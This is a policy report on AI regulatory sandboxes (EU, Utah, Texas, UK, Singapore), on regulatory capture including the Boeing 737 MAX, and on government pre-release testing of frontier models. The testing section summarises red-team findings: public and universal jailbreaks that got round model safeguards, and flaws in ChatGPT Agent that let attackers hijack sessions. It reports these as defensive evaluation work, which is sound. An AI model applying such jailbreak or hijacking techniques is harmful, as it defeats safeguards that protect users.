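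It isn't known how often tests lead to rule changes, because regulators rarely record which test prompted a change and a rule usually has several causes. Japan's scooter companies, for instance, also lobbied for the new law. The OECD reports that even South Korea, which has run experiments in many sectors, finds it hard to turn results into better rules. A policy note by CybeRights (2026) concludes that AI sandboxes will deliver on their promise only if authorities deliberately design them for learning. As a simple first step, regulators could name the tests they relied on whenever they change a rule.

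### Public exit reports in Norway and the UK

Data protection authorities have done more than most financial regulators to share individual results. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) completed a pilot sandbox in September 2020, and Norway's authority, Datatilsynet, opened one for AI soon afterwards. Datatilsynet received 25 applications for four places in its first round, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Regulatory Sandboxes are Gaining Traction with European Data Protection Authorities* (2021). With so few places, most of the benefit had to come from what the authority published, and it planned to use the projects to write guidelines for other organisations.

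One of the first Norwegian participants was NAV, the state welfare agency. It wanted to predict how long people would be on sick leave, to help its staff decide whom to call to a meeting. The public exit report separated two legal questions that are easy to confuse. NAV had a fairly good legal basis for using a prediction to support a decision, but it was much less clear whether the agency could train the model on the records of people who had already returned to work. Any public agency that wants to train a model on old case files faces the second question, and can read the report's reasoning without applying to the sandbox.

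In the UK, an education technology body called Jisc used the ICO's sandbox to work out how universities could analyse student data to find students who might need support. Jisc then produced a code of practice that any university could adopt, so the work can benefit more institutions than an informal steer from the FCA, which helps only the firm that asked.

An exit report gives outsiders less certainty than it gives the participant, because a small difference in the facts may change the legal answer. It is also hard to tell how many people use the reports. *Learning from Practice* (2025), by CIPL, a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, warns that exit reports may achieve little unless regulators also build the lessons into their ordinary work.

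### Trade secrets

When a sandbox test's results are published, competitors can read for free what the participant paid to learn. Suppose a firm spends £100,000 on a test that settles a legal question, and 50 competitors have the same question. Publishing the answer could save the competitors a lot of money, but the firm would lose its head start. CIPL found that firms hesitate to join sandboxes for this reason, and because they fear bad publicity, leaks of commercial information and enforcement. Ahern (2025) also identifies confidentiality as a concern for firms considering the EU's AI sandboxes.

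A regulator can avoid much of this conflict by publishing its legal reasoning and the type of fault it found, while withholding the firm's code, data and business plans. NAV's report was useful to other agencies even if they never saw the model. The regulator can also delay publication until the product is on sale.

Failures are harder to publish than successes. A firm will happily agree to a report that praises its product, but other firms may learn more from one that describes a serious fault. If participants can veto publication, the public record will make the test results look better than they were. Under the EU AI Act, for example, an exit report becomes public only if both the participant and the authority agree. A regulator that wants a fair record should tell applicants what it will publish before they join.

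### The proposed Council Recommendation

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed common principles for sandboxes across the EU, alongside a law called the European Innovation Act. The Commission's press release, reproduced in Europalov's *(Forslag) Rådsrekommandasjon (EU) .../... om felles prinsipper for regulatoriske sandkasser* (2026), describes a common framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. The Commission says that member states' different approaches create uncertainty for firms. It had already issued staff guidance on sandboxes and similar trials in *Regulatory learning in the EU* (2023).

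The proposal is for a Council Recommendation, which member states would not have to follow. National ministers will consider it in the Competitiveness Council. According to a Dutch government note in 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), the Commission did not prepare an impact assessment, the usual official estimate of costs and benefits.

Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that the proposal is more ambitious than it looks, and calls it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Normally the Commission or a national government decides which rules to simplify. Sandboxes could instead identify these rules through firms' tests. If drone companies in six countries tested deliveries and found that the same paperwork delayed them without making anyone safer, their regulators would have good evidence for removing it. Common principles would make the six tests easier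 to compare.

The idea is plausible, but it depends on governments acting on the evidence, which a recommendation doesn't oblige them to do. The evidence could also be one-sided, because firms have a strong reason to report rules that are too strict and little reason to report rules that are too weak. A regulator that learns mainly from sandbox participants may therefore simplify rules that protect people who never took part.

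### How closeness biases a regulator

Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the firms it oversees. It doesn't require bribery, or even bad intentions.

In new industries, regulators probably become biased most often because they depend on firms for expertise. A regulator with two machine-learning specialists may have to ask a developer how its model works, which tests are suitable and what the results mean. The developer may answer honestly and still leave out risks it hasn't thought about.

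Staff also move between regulators and firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because winning difficult cases made them more attractive to employers. The effect of these moves seems to depend on whether future employers reward leniency or skill. Regulators of new technology also need to hire from industry, so a complete ban on such moves would worsen their lack of expertise.

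A legal duty to promote the industry creates another conflict. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974 and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Federal Aviation Administration had a duty to promote aviation until 1996. The FCA has had a secondary objective to support growth and competitiveness since 2023. The US government's AI testing centre is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

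Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many US banks on a fixed schedule, so Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) could compare the ratings each gave the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. The researchers linked this partly to state examiners' greater concern for the local economy, and found no evidence that the prospect of jobs in banking explained it.

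Finally, officials may be reluctant to find fault with a product they helped to shape. The FDA worked unusually closely with the drug company Biogen on Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, after two large trials gave conflicting results. Congressional investigators counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges in a year, and found that the FDA had not properly documented all its contacts. FDA staff and Biogen then wrote a joint briefing for the agency's outside advisers. None of the 11 advisers voted that the evidence showed the drug worked, but the FDA approved it in 2021 on different grounds. The lack of other treatments, rather than the work with Biogen, may have swayed the FDA, but the missing records make this hard to judge.

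### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA must certify a new aircraft design before US airlines can fly passengers in it. It doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so the law allows it to delegate work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 people did this work, and an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw them. Boeing paid these employees, but some of them were supposed to represent the FAA.

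Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new, fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some situations, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. The original version used only one sensor at a time.

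The FAA delegated most of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing, including much of the safety assessment of the flight-control software MCAS, and certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air flight made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 157.

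Important information did not reach the FAA staff who needed it.

| What Boeing knew | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|
| In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS fault and called the result catastrophic | Boeing did not report it |
| By 2016, MCAS could move the tail about four times as far as first planned, and could act at low speed | FAA flight-test staff knew, but key engineers and the group that set pilot training did not |
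| In 2017 Boeing found that a warning of disagreement between the sensors did not work on most of the aircraft | Boeing told the FAA after the first crash |

Boeing also had a financial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, so many pilots didn't know the system existed.

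### What the inquiries found

In October 2019, reviewers from several countries' aviation authorities reported that Boeing's documents had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete system. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing was assessing it properly. The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

In September 2020, the transport committee of the US House of Representatives went further, describing a conflict of interest among these employees, some of whom knew about the simulator result but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. The committee also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected.

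A separate committee appointed by the US transport secretary was more favourable. In January 2020 it judged the delegation system effective and recommended keeping it. Supporters of delegation can also point out that a firm could deceive a regulator that delegated nothing. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the one prosecutors charged.

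But deception can't explain what happened after the first crash. By then the FAA knew about MCAS, and in December 2018 it estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It let the aircraft keep flying because it thought a warning to pilots would be enough while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when most other major regulators had already done so.

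Congress changed the system in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it at a large manufacturer, and the law forbids managers to interfere with those employees' work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's input. Before delegating work on a new critical feature, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

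The act required an expert panel to examine safety culture at manufacturers. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the employees who act for the FAA in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation against them, but that managers could still influence their pay and decide whom to lay off. These findings are modest evidence that the reform helped. A month earlier, a door plug had blown off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. The fault was in manufacturing rather than design, but US investigators said that weak FAA oversight had contributed.

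### Safeguards and whether they work

Officials who decide on a firm's product would be less reluctant to find fault if other staff had advised the firm. In 2019 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, suggested that the EMA separate the two roles as far as possible for medicines. The comparison of federal and state bank examiners is the best evidence that more distant officials are tougher, although the two groups differ in other ways too.

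Separating the staff who advise a firm from those who make decisions about it also loses knowledge, because a new officer has to learn about the product from the beginning. The FCA keeps the same officer where it can, while ASIC's licensing staff start without the sandbox results. A sensible compromise is to give the deciding staff the full written record of the advice without involving the advisers in the decision.

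Written records let outsiders check whether officials gave a firm special treatment, if the records are complete. They probably discourage some improper contact, but this effect is hard to measure. Records also can't show what the firm never told the regulator, and such omissions were the main problem with MCAS before the first crash.

There is better evidence that publication changes how firms behave. Bennear and Olmstead (2008) found that larger water suppliers in Massachusetts reduced their violations by 30–44% after a law required them to mail water quality reports to their customers. This suggests that public results put pressure on firms even when a regulator is reluctant to act, though the study doesn't show that publication makes a regulator less biased.

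Outside review has the strongest evidence, which comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some factories to a different system, in which auditors were allocated at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some measurements, and auditors later earned bonuses for accuracy. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

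The researchers introduced most of these changes together, so it isn't clear how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to measure twice than the safety of a new aircraft or AI model. Outside reviewers also need some influence over the decision, since the FDA's advisers on Aduhelm were independent and the agency approved the drug against their advice.

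## Sandboxes for AI products

An EU AI sandbox helps a firm comply with the AI Act, which stays in force, whereas Utah and Texas let a firm temporarily set aside some state rules. Both kinds of sandbox mainly suit companies that make AI applications. Frontier developers have less reason to join, and in the EU they can't enter a new model by itself.

### Entering an EU sandbox

The AI Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. In November the Commission added detailed rules in Implementing Regulation 2026/2487. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reproduces its recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain an EU law's purpose.

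Suppose a start-up called Velda has built software that ranks job applicants using another company's language model. The software is high-risk, so it must meet certain requirements, including those on data quality and human oversight. Velda doesn't know how much of the reasoning behind a ranking a recruiter needs to see.

Any company that provides an AI system, or plans to, can apply to a sandbox. According to newmoney's *ΕΕ*, the system must not be on the market yet, unless the company has changed it substantially. Authorities select projects using common criteria. They look for a specific legal or practical difficulty, a novel system and a public benefit, and they consider whether resolving that difficulty would help other firms in the same sector. The FCA's criteria are similar but give less weight to what the regulator would learn.

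Start-ups and other small firms have priority. They take part for free unless their project causes exceptional costs, while larger companies may have to cover what their participation costs the authority. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applicants should receive a decision within three months. They can also appeal, whereas the FCA doesn't allow appeals against first-stage rejections.

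Velda and the authority next agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the test's objectives, its safeguards and the support the authority will provide. If Velda wants to try its software on real job applicants, the plan must cover that too. The Act sets no standard exposure cap, so they must agree on any limit themselves. They might decide that recruiters will see Velda's ranking only after drawing up their own shortlist, so that a bad ranking can't prevent anyone from getting an interview.

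The Act does relax one restriction inside the sandbox. Participants may reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose if they are developing a system of substantial public interest in a field such as health, transport or public administration. NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, lacked this kind of permission when it wanted to train a model on old sick-leave records. Velda's hiring software probably wouldn't qualify.

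### Supervision, fines and liability

During the test, the authority advises Velda on how the Act applies and watches for risks. The data protection authority also takes part, because the software processes personal data. If the test reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Velda must reduce it. If Velda can't, the authority can suspend the test or Velda's participation, temporarily or permanently. It must inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces much of the Act, of any suspension (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*).

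In return, Velda gets some protection from fines. Under the text published by Prighter, a compliance company, authorities can't fine a participant for breaching the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and terms and follows their guidance in good faith. The protection covers another law, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the test and gave guidance on it.

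This is a much firmer promise than an informal steer from the FCA, but small firms may not gain much from it. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk requirements is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. If Velda's turnover were €2 million, the protection could save it at most €60,000. The Act also exempts most pre-market testing, but not tests in real-world conditions, so a firm that tests only in its own laboratory has little need of the protection.

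Velda remains liable for any damage the test causes to other people. If its software discriminated against older applicants, they could sue under national law even if Velda had followed all the authority's advice. This liability protects people who never agreed to an experiment and gives Velda a reason to be careful even when it no longer fears a fine.

### What the exit report is worth

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the test's activities and results. If Velda asks, the authority also provides written proof of what Velda successfully completed. Authorities that check products on the market should take both documents into account positively, as should notified bodies, the organisations that certify some products. This is meant to speed up the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. But neither document is an approval or creates a legal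 presumption that the software complies with the Act.

Velda would save little time this way, because providers of hiring software do their own conformity assessments. The exit report would be more useful if an authority later questioned the product. A company making an AI medical device could gain more, since it often needs a certificate from a notified body.

### Whether a general-purpose model can enter

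The Act distinguishes AI systems from general-purpose models, and its sandboxes are for systems. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (European Parliament Think Tank, 2026) gives the Act's definition of a sandbox, which covers the development and testing of an innovative AI system, and the 2026 amendments keep this wording. One recital of the implementing regulation opens the sandboxes to "any provider or prospective provider" within the scope of the Act, which includes model developers, but the recitals consistently describe what is being tested as a system. OpenAI could therefore apply with ChatGPT, which is an application, but not with its underlying model.

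A developer could easily get around this distinction by adding a chat window to its new model. The model still wouldn't be tested for dangerous capabilities, the test that matters most for a frontier model, because the sandbox helps with the rules for systems. The Act's duties on dangerous capabilities apply to the model, and the AI Office enforces them separately. An ordinary chatbot isn't a high-risk system, so the sandbox might have little to examine beyond whether users know they are talking to a machine.

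The amended Act also lets the AI Office open its own EU-level sandbox. The sandbox would cover systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group developed both, with exceptions for uses such as critical infrastructure. It would also cover AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT would qualify, but Velda wouldn't, because it uses another company's model.

This is the closest EU law comes to a sandbox for frontier developers. But the AI Office may choose not to open it, and small and medium-sized firms would have priority if it did. Few small firms build both a general-purpose model and an application on top of it, so the firms with priority may not be eligible.

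### Spain's pilot

GLACIS's *Spain's Implementation Status* records that Spain created its sandbox by decree in November 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act. In 2025 Spain selected 12 high-risk systems in fields including biometrics, employment and medical devices. The companies worked through the Act's requirements on their own products, with help from the government and its advisers. The pilot therefore tested the law as much as the products, since it could show which requirements companies found hard to put into practice.

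The pilot's main public result was a set of 16 guidance documents, released on 16 December 2025. They include templates for managing risks, outlines for technical documentation and notes on conformity assessment, according to GLACIS, which sells compliance services. A company like Velda can use these without joining a sandbox, so the pilot may help far more than 12 firms. But we can't tell from general guidance whether the 12 systems became safer.

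Starting the pilot early also had a drawback, because the rules later changed. Spain's AI agency had warned that it might have to revise the documents once the EU amended the Act. The amendments then postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, and allowed more firms to use simplified documentation. Companies got help sooner, but they now have to check which parts of it still apply.

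### Capacity, coordination and attractiveness

Ahern warns that national authorities may lack the capacity to run the EU's sandboxes, may interpret the AI Act differently from one another and may struggle to attract companies.

The authorities need staff who understand machine learning, product safety, data protection and discrimination law. The European Parliament Think Tank notes that some countries have much more of this expertise than others. Germany's network regulator and federal data protection commissioner rehearsed a sandbox with the state of Hesse before the deadline (Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation des Landes Hessen, 2026). Small countries can share a sandbox with their neighbours instead of each hiring a full team.

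The timetable is still tight even with the extra year, because the sandboxes are due only four months before the first high-risk requirements take effect. A firm that began a six-month test on the day the sandboxes were due would finish two months after it had to comply.

Coordination matters because a company may pick the country with the most lenient sandbox. Ahern calls this sandbox arbitrage and argues that the Commission and the European AI Board, where member states coordinate, need to set clear common rules. The implementing regulation does much of this by giving authorities the same selection criteria and templates. It also aims for each country to recognise results from the others, but this could encourage arbitrage. If every country accepts Velda's exit report, Velda has more reason to get it from the least demanding authority. Shared templates can't fully prevent this, because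 two authorities can apply different standards when filling in the same form.

Attracting companies may be the hardest of the three problems. A firm that joins gets advice and some protection from fines, but no waiver of the Act's requirements and no approval at the end. It also shows its product's weaknesses to an authority that may later investigate it.

The Act also lets providers of high-risk systems test them in real-world conditions outside a sandbox if they submit a plan to the authority. In most countries, they can go ahead if they hear nothing within 30 days. These tests can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. The 2026 amendments opened this route to more products, including AI medical devices. A firm that just wants data from real users will probably choose this option, while the sandbox makes more sense for a firm like Velda that doesn't know what the law requires.

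### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign an agreement to waive particular state rules for a company during a trial. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. A licensed clinician would normally have to approve each renewal. That rule blocked Doctronic's product, so advice alone couldn't have helped the company.

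The patient answers health questions, and the system checks the answers and the patient's prescription history. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. The agreement covered about 190 common medicines and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

In the trial, doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could renew medicines in that class on its own. This is a sensible way to limit early harm, but 250 cases can't rule out rare errors. Even if the doctors found no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%.

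Doctronic gave the state evidence that its system had agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This is encouraging, but the company supplied the figures itself, and treating a new complaint is a different task from renewing a prescription. The most useful evidence would compare the number of patients harmed by a wrong renewal with the number harmed by waiting for a doctor.

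That second number gives supporters of the agreement a good argument. People who can't get a quick appointment sometimes stop taking their medicine, so requiring a clinician every time causes harm that rarely appears in safety statistics. The state also can't find out whether the rule is still necessary if nobody is allowed to test the alternative.

Utah has used this work to add protections as well as remove them. Its office studied mental health chatbots and signed an early agreement with ElizaChat, which makes a chatbot for teenagers. In 2025 the state passed a law that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies can do with users' data.

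Like states with fintech sandboxes, Utah can waive only its own rules. If the Food and Drug Administration decided that Doctronic's system was a medical device, the agreement would not protect the company.

### Texas and the SANDBOX Act

Texas set up a similar scheme in its AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A company applies to the state's Department of Information Resources with a description of its system, an assessment of the benefits and risks, and a plan for dealing with harm. It also needs the approval of any agency whose rules would be waived. Once admitted, it can test the system for up to 36 months without the state licence it would otherwise need. It must report every quarter on the system's performance, risks and user feedback. Texas can't waive the AI law's own prohibitions, such as the ban on systems designed to encourage self-harm.

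Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would offer waivers at the federal level. A company would tell the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy which federal rule blocks its product, what the public would gain and how it would limit the risks. The office would send the application to the agency that enforces the rule, which would have 90 days to decide. If the agency didn't reply, the office could presume it had no objection. The company could appeal to the office if the agency refused. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed four times, for a maximum of ten years.

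| | EU sandbox | Utah | Texas | SANDBOX Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A national authority, or the AI Office for its own sandbox | The state's AI office | The Department of Information Resources, with the agencies concerned | The agency concerned, with an appeal to the White House |
| Which rules can be relaxed | Only limits on reusing some personal data | State rules | State rules, except the AI law's prohibitions | Federal rules |
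| Longest test | As agreed in the plan | Two years | Three years, unless the state extends it | Ten years |

Cruz introduced the bill in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which he chairs. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

Supporters argue that many federal rules assume a person is driving a vehicle, reading a scan or signing a form, and that agencies can take years to rewrite them. They add that a federal waiver would reach rules that state sandboxes can't. They also note that the White House office would report to Congress every year on which rules had proved unnecessary, so a successful trial could lead to a permanent change for every company. Participants would have to report serious harm within 72 hours, rather than quarterly, as in Texas.

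The Center for American Progress opposes the bill, arguing that it would let AI companies escape rules that protect the public. On appeal, a small White House office could overrule an agency that has regulated medical devices for decades and would usually know more about their risks. A busy agency could also lose its say by missing the deadline. Australia's sandbox also grants permission automatically if the regulator doesn't respond, but strict exposure caps limit the damage. The bill would leave such limits to the terms of each waiver.

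The bill would also make federal law less of a check on states competing to relax their rules. If a company could get both federal and state waivers, protection would depend more on the conditions attached to them.

The case for a waiver is strongest when one identifiable rule blocks a product and the company can test the product on a small scale. A two-year waiver suits such a test, but a product that has operated under a waiver for ten years is no longer an experiment.

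### Schemes in the UK and Singapore

The UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab in October 2025. It would let companies test AI products in sectors such as healthcare, transport and professional services while regulators temporarily changed or suspended particular rules. The government said it would not relax fundamental rights, workers' protections or safety rules. The proposal is closer to Utah's model than to the EU's, though it puts more rules off limits.

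The FCA has two schemes for AI in finance, and neither waives any rules. Its Supercharged Sandbox gives firms computing power, Nvidia software and artificial data so they can experiment before they have a finished product. AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use AI with real customers. The FCA and a technical partner, Advai, help them decide how to test and monitor it. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Large banks can benefit because their difficulty is judging whether an AI system works safely, which a legal department can't do alone.

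The UK may also link sandbox testing more closely to approval in medicine. A health bill described in Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) would let ministers create a licensing system in which the medicines regulator, the MHRA, could assess and license devices directly. A company that had tested its product in the AI Airlock could then apply to the regulator that had supervised the test, instead of starting again with a separate approved body. This would make the Airlock more attractive, but officials might become reluctant to reject a product they helped develop.

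Singapore's 2025 assurance pilot addressed the shortage of good tests by matching 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. Participants learned little about their own products from general benchmarks. A hospital that uses AI to summarise medical records, for example, needs to know whether a summary leaves out an allergy. Participants often had to create test data from scratch, and they learned more when they examined each stage of a system, not only its final answer. Many used another AI model to grade the results but found that people still had to check the grading. These lessons come from a few months of work on a small number of products, but they are practical enough for other companies to try.

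### Who takes part

Most participants in these schemes are companies that build or use applications. Spain tested high-risk systems, Utah has worked with health start-ups, and the FCA has worked with banks and insurers. The companies' questions are specific enough to be answered in a sandbox. Doctronic wanted to renew prescriptions without a doctor, and Velda would want to know what a recruiter has to see.

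Frontier developers seldom enter new models in sandboxes, partly because they usually need no licence and so gain little from a waiver. Another reason is that sandbox regulators normally ask what a product is for, who will use it and which rule causes difficulty. A developer can answer these questions for a medical chatbot, but not for a new general-purpose model on which other companies may later build thousands of products.

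Sandboxes still examine frontier models indirectly, because many applications run on those models. The amended AI Act makes this easier by requiring the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the maker needs. If Velda found that its software ranked women lower, it could use this access to work out whether the fault lay in its own code or in the language model.

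But start-ups like Velda usually get access to a model only after its developer releases it. By the time a sandbox found a dangerous fault in the model, millions of people might already be using it.

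## Government testing of frontier models before release

The US and UK governments ask frontier developers for early access to their models so that government staff can test them for dangerous faults before release. Developers provide this access voluntarily. The staff tell the developer what they found, but they can't forbid the release.

### The agreements since 2024

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, announced the first two US agreements on 29 August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. They provide for access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work closely with its UK counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*,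 describes the agreements as not legally binding, which would mean a company could withhold a model without breaking the law.

The arrangement continued under the Trump administration, which in 2025 renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a stronger focus on national security. MeriTalk reported that CAISI then renegotiated the two agreements to match the new priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

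Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. When a model refuses to discuss hacking, testers learn little about how well it could hack if someone bypassed its safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The announcement mentions no minimum period of access and no requirement that developers wait for the results before releasing a model.

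### What the tests have found

In November 2024 the US and UK institutes published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about four weeks after the company released it. They had tested its knowledge of biology, its ability to hack and to write software, and its safeguards. The model solved 32.5% of a set of public hacking exercises, and the best comparison model solved 35%. When US testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, the model in most cases answered requests it should have refused.

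A month later the institutes reported on OpenAI's o1, which was also already on sale. It solved 18 of 40 public hacking exercises (45%), compared with 14 (35%) for the best earlier model tested. Three of the 18 were cryptography problems that none of the other models had solved. O1 was therefore somewhat better at such exercises, but the test did not measure how much it would help a real attacker.

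Neither test is known to have delayed a release. The institutes had limited time and described their findings as preliminary. They compared each model with others and did not judge whether it was safe enough to release. Such a report helps a government track how quickly capabilities are growing but does not set a threshold for developers to stay below.

Later tests did change products. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their security after joint US and UK evaluations. OpenAI said that CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for the user. An attacker who combined these flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, though the product was already public. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a universal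 jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

These accounts come from the companies, but they are credible because both describe embarrassing faults. Such faults are also the easiest kind of finding to act on. Everyone agrees that a stranger shouldn't be able to take over a user's session, and a programmer can fix the flaw. If testers instead find that a model is very good at hacking, the developer can strengthen the safeguards or restrict who gets the model, but it loses customers either way.

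### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK began testing before the US agreements existed. It set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. Leading developers agreed there that governments had a role in testing new models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had still not given the institute early access. That June, Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet after letting the institute test it, and the institute shared its results with its US counterpart.

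The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not a regulator. No law requires a developer to give it a model. The government has since signed broader memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that include work with the institute, but these are voluntary too.

In December 2025 the institute published a report on trends across the more than 30 models it had tested in two years. Its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined, but jailbreaks were getting harder to find. They needed about 10 minutes to get round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. A seven-hour task will stop many people, though not a determined expert. The public could not have learned of this trend from a report on a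 single model.

Most frontier developers are American, so the UK has less power over them than the US government does. The UK can't use American export controls and is a smaller customer. Its access depends largely on whether companies find the tests useful and trust the testers with their secrets. This gives the institute reason to test well, but also to avoid annoying the companies.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

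President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 added a second route into government testing, led by security and economic officials, who had debated it for weeks. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted first access to new models without the power to block their release. Under a draft of the order, the government would reportedly have asked for access up to 90 days before release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Trump postponed the signing and that the final order cut the period to 30 days.

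The order, as published by the White House, gives officials 60 days to set up four steps. It gives leading roles to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

| Step | Who acts | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Classified benchmark of hacking ability | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, consulting NIST and White House officials | Which tasks count and what score is too high |
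| Designation as a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA, consulting other officials | How a developer could contest the decision |
| Government access for up to 30 days | The developer, if it chooses to take part | When officials must report what they found |
| Selection of trusted partners for early access | The developer and the government together | Who qualifies |

A developer can't work out in advance whether the order covers its model, because the federal threshold depends on a secret test. A developer with a model that is good at hacking therefore has to ask officials, which the order lets it do while the model is still under development. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois instead use the amount of training computation,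 which a company can calculate itself.

The law firm also points out that the 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give its model to a group of banks and software companies on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else on 1 April. Government access could begin on 30 January, 61 days before the public release. If the dropped draft counted back from the public release, as Srivastava of Reuters reported, citing The Information, access would have begun on 1 January. The final order would then give testers about two-thirds of the time in the draft, rather than a third. But the final order makes no provision for a developer that skips the partner stage.

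Trusted partners matter because a model that can find software flaws can also help repair them. A bank with early access can fix its systems before attackers get the same tool. The order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The government therefore tests models and, in effect, helps decide which organisations can start defending themselves early.

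The order covers only cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be a covered model, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

Developers also get few guarantees. The order requires officials to protect a participant's confidential information and intellectual property, but it leaves the details to the framework and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. However, the clause ruling out a mandatory licence prevents officials from using this part of the order to make participation compulsory.

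### GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5

The government intervened in two releases before the framework was ready. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch, according to an unnamed source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

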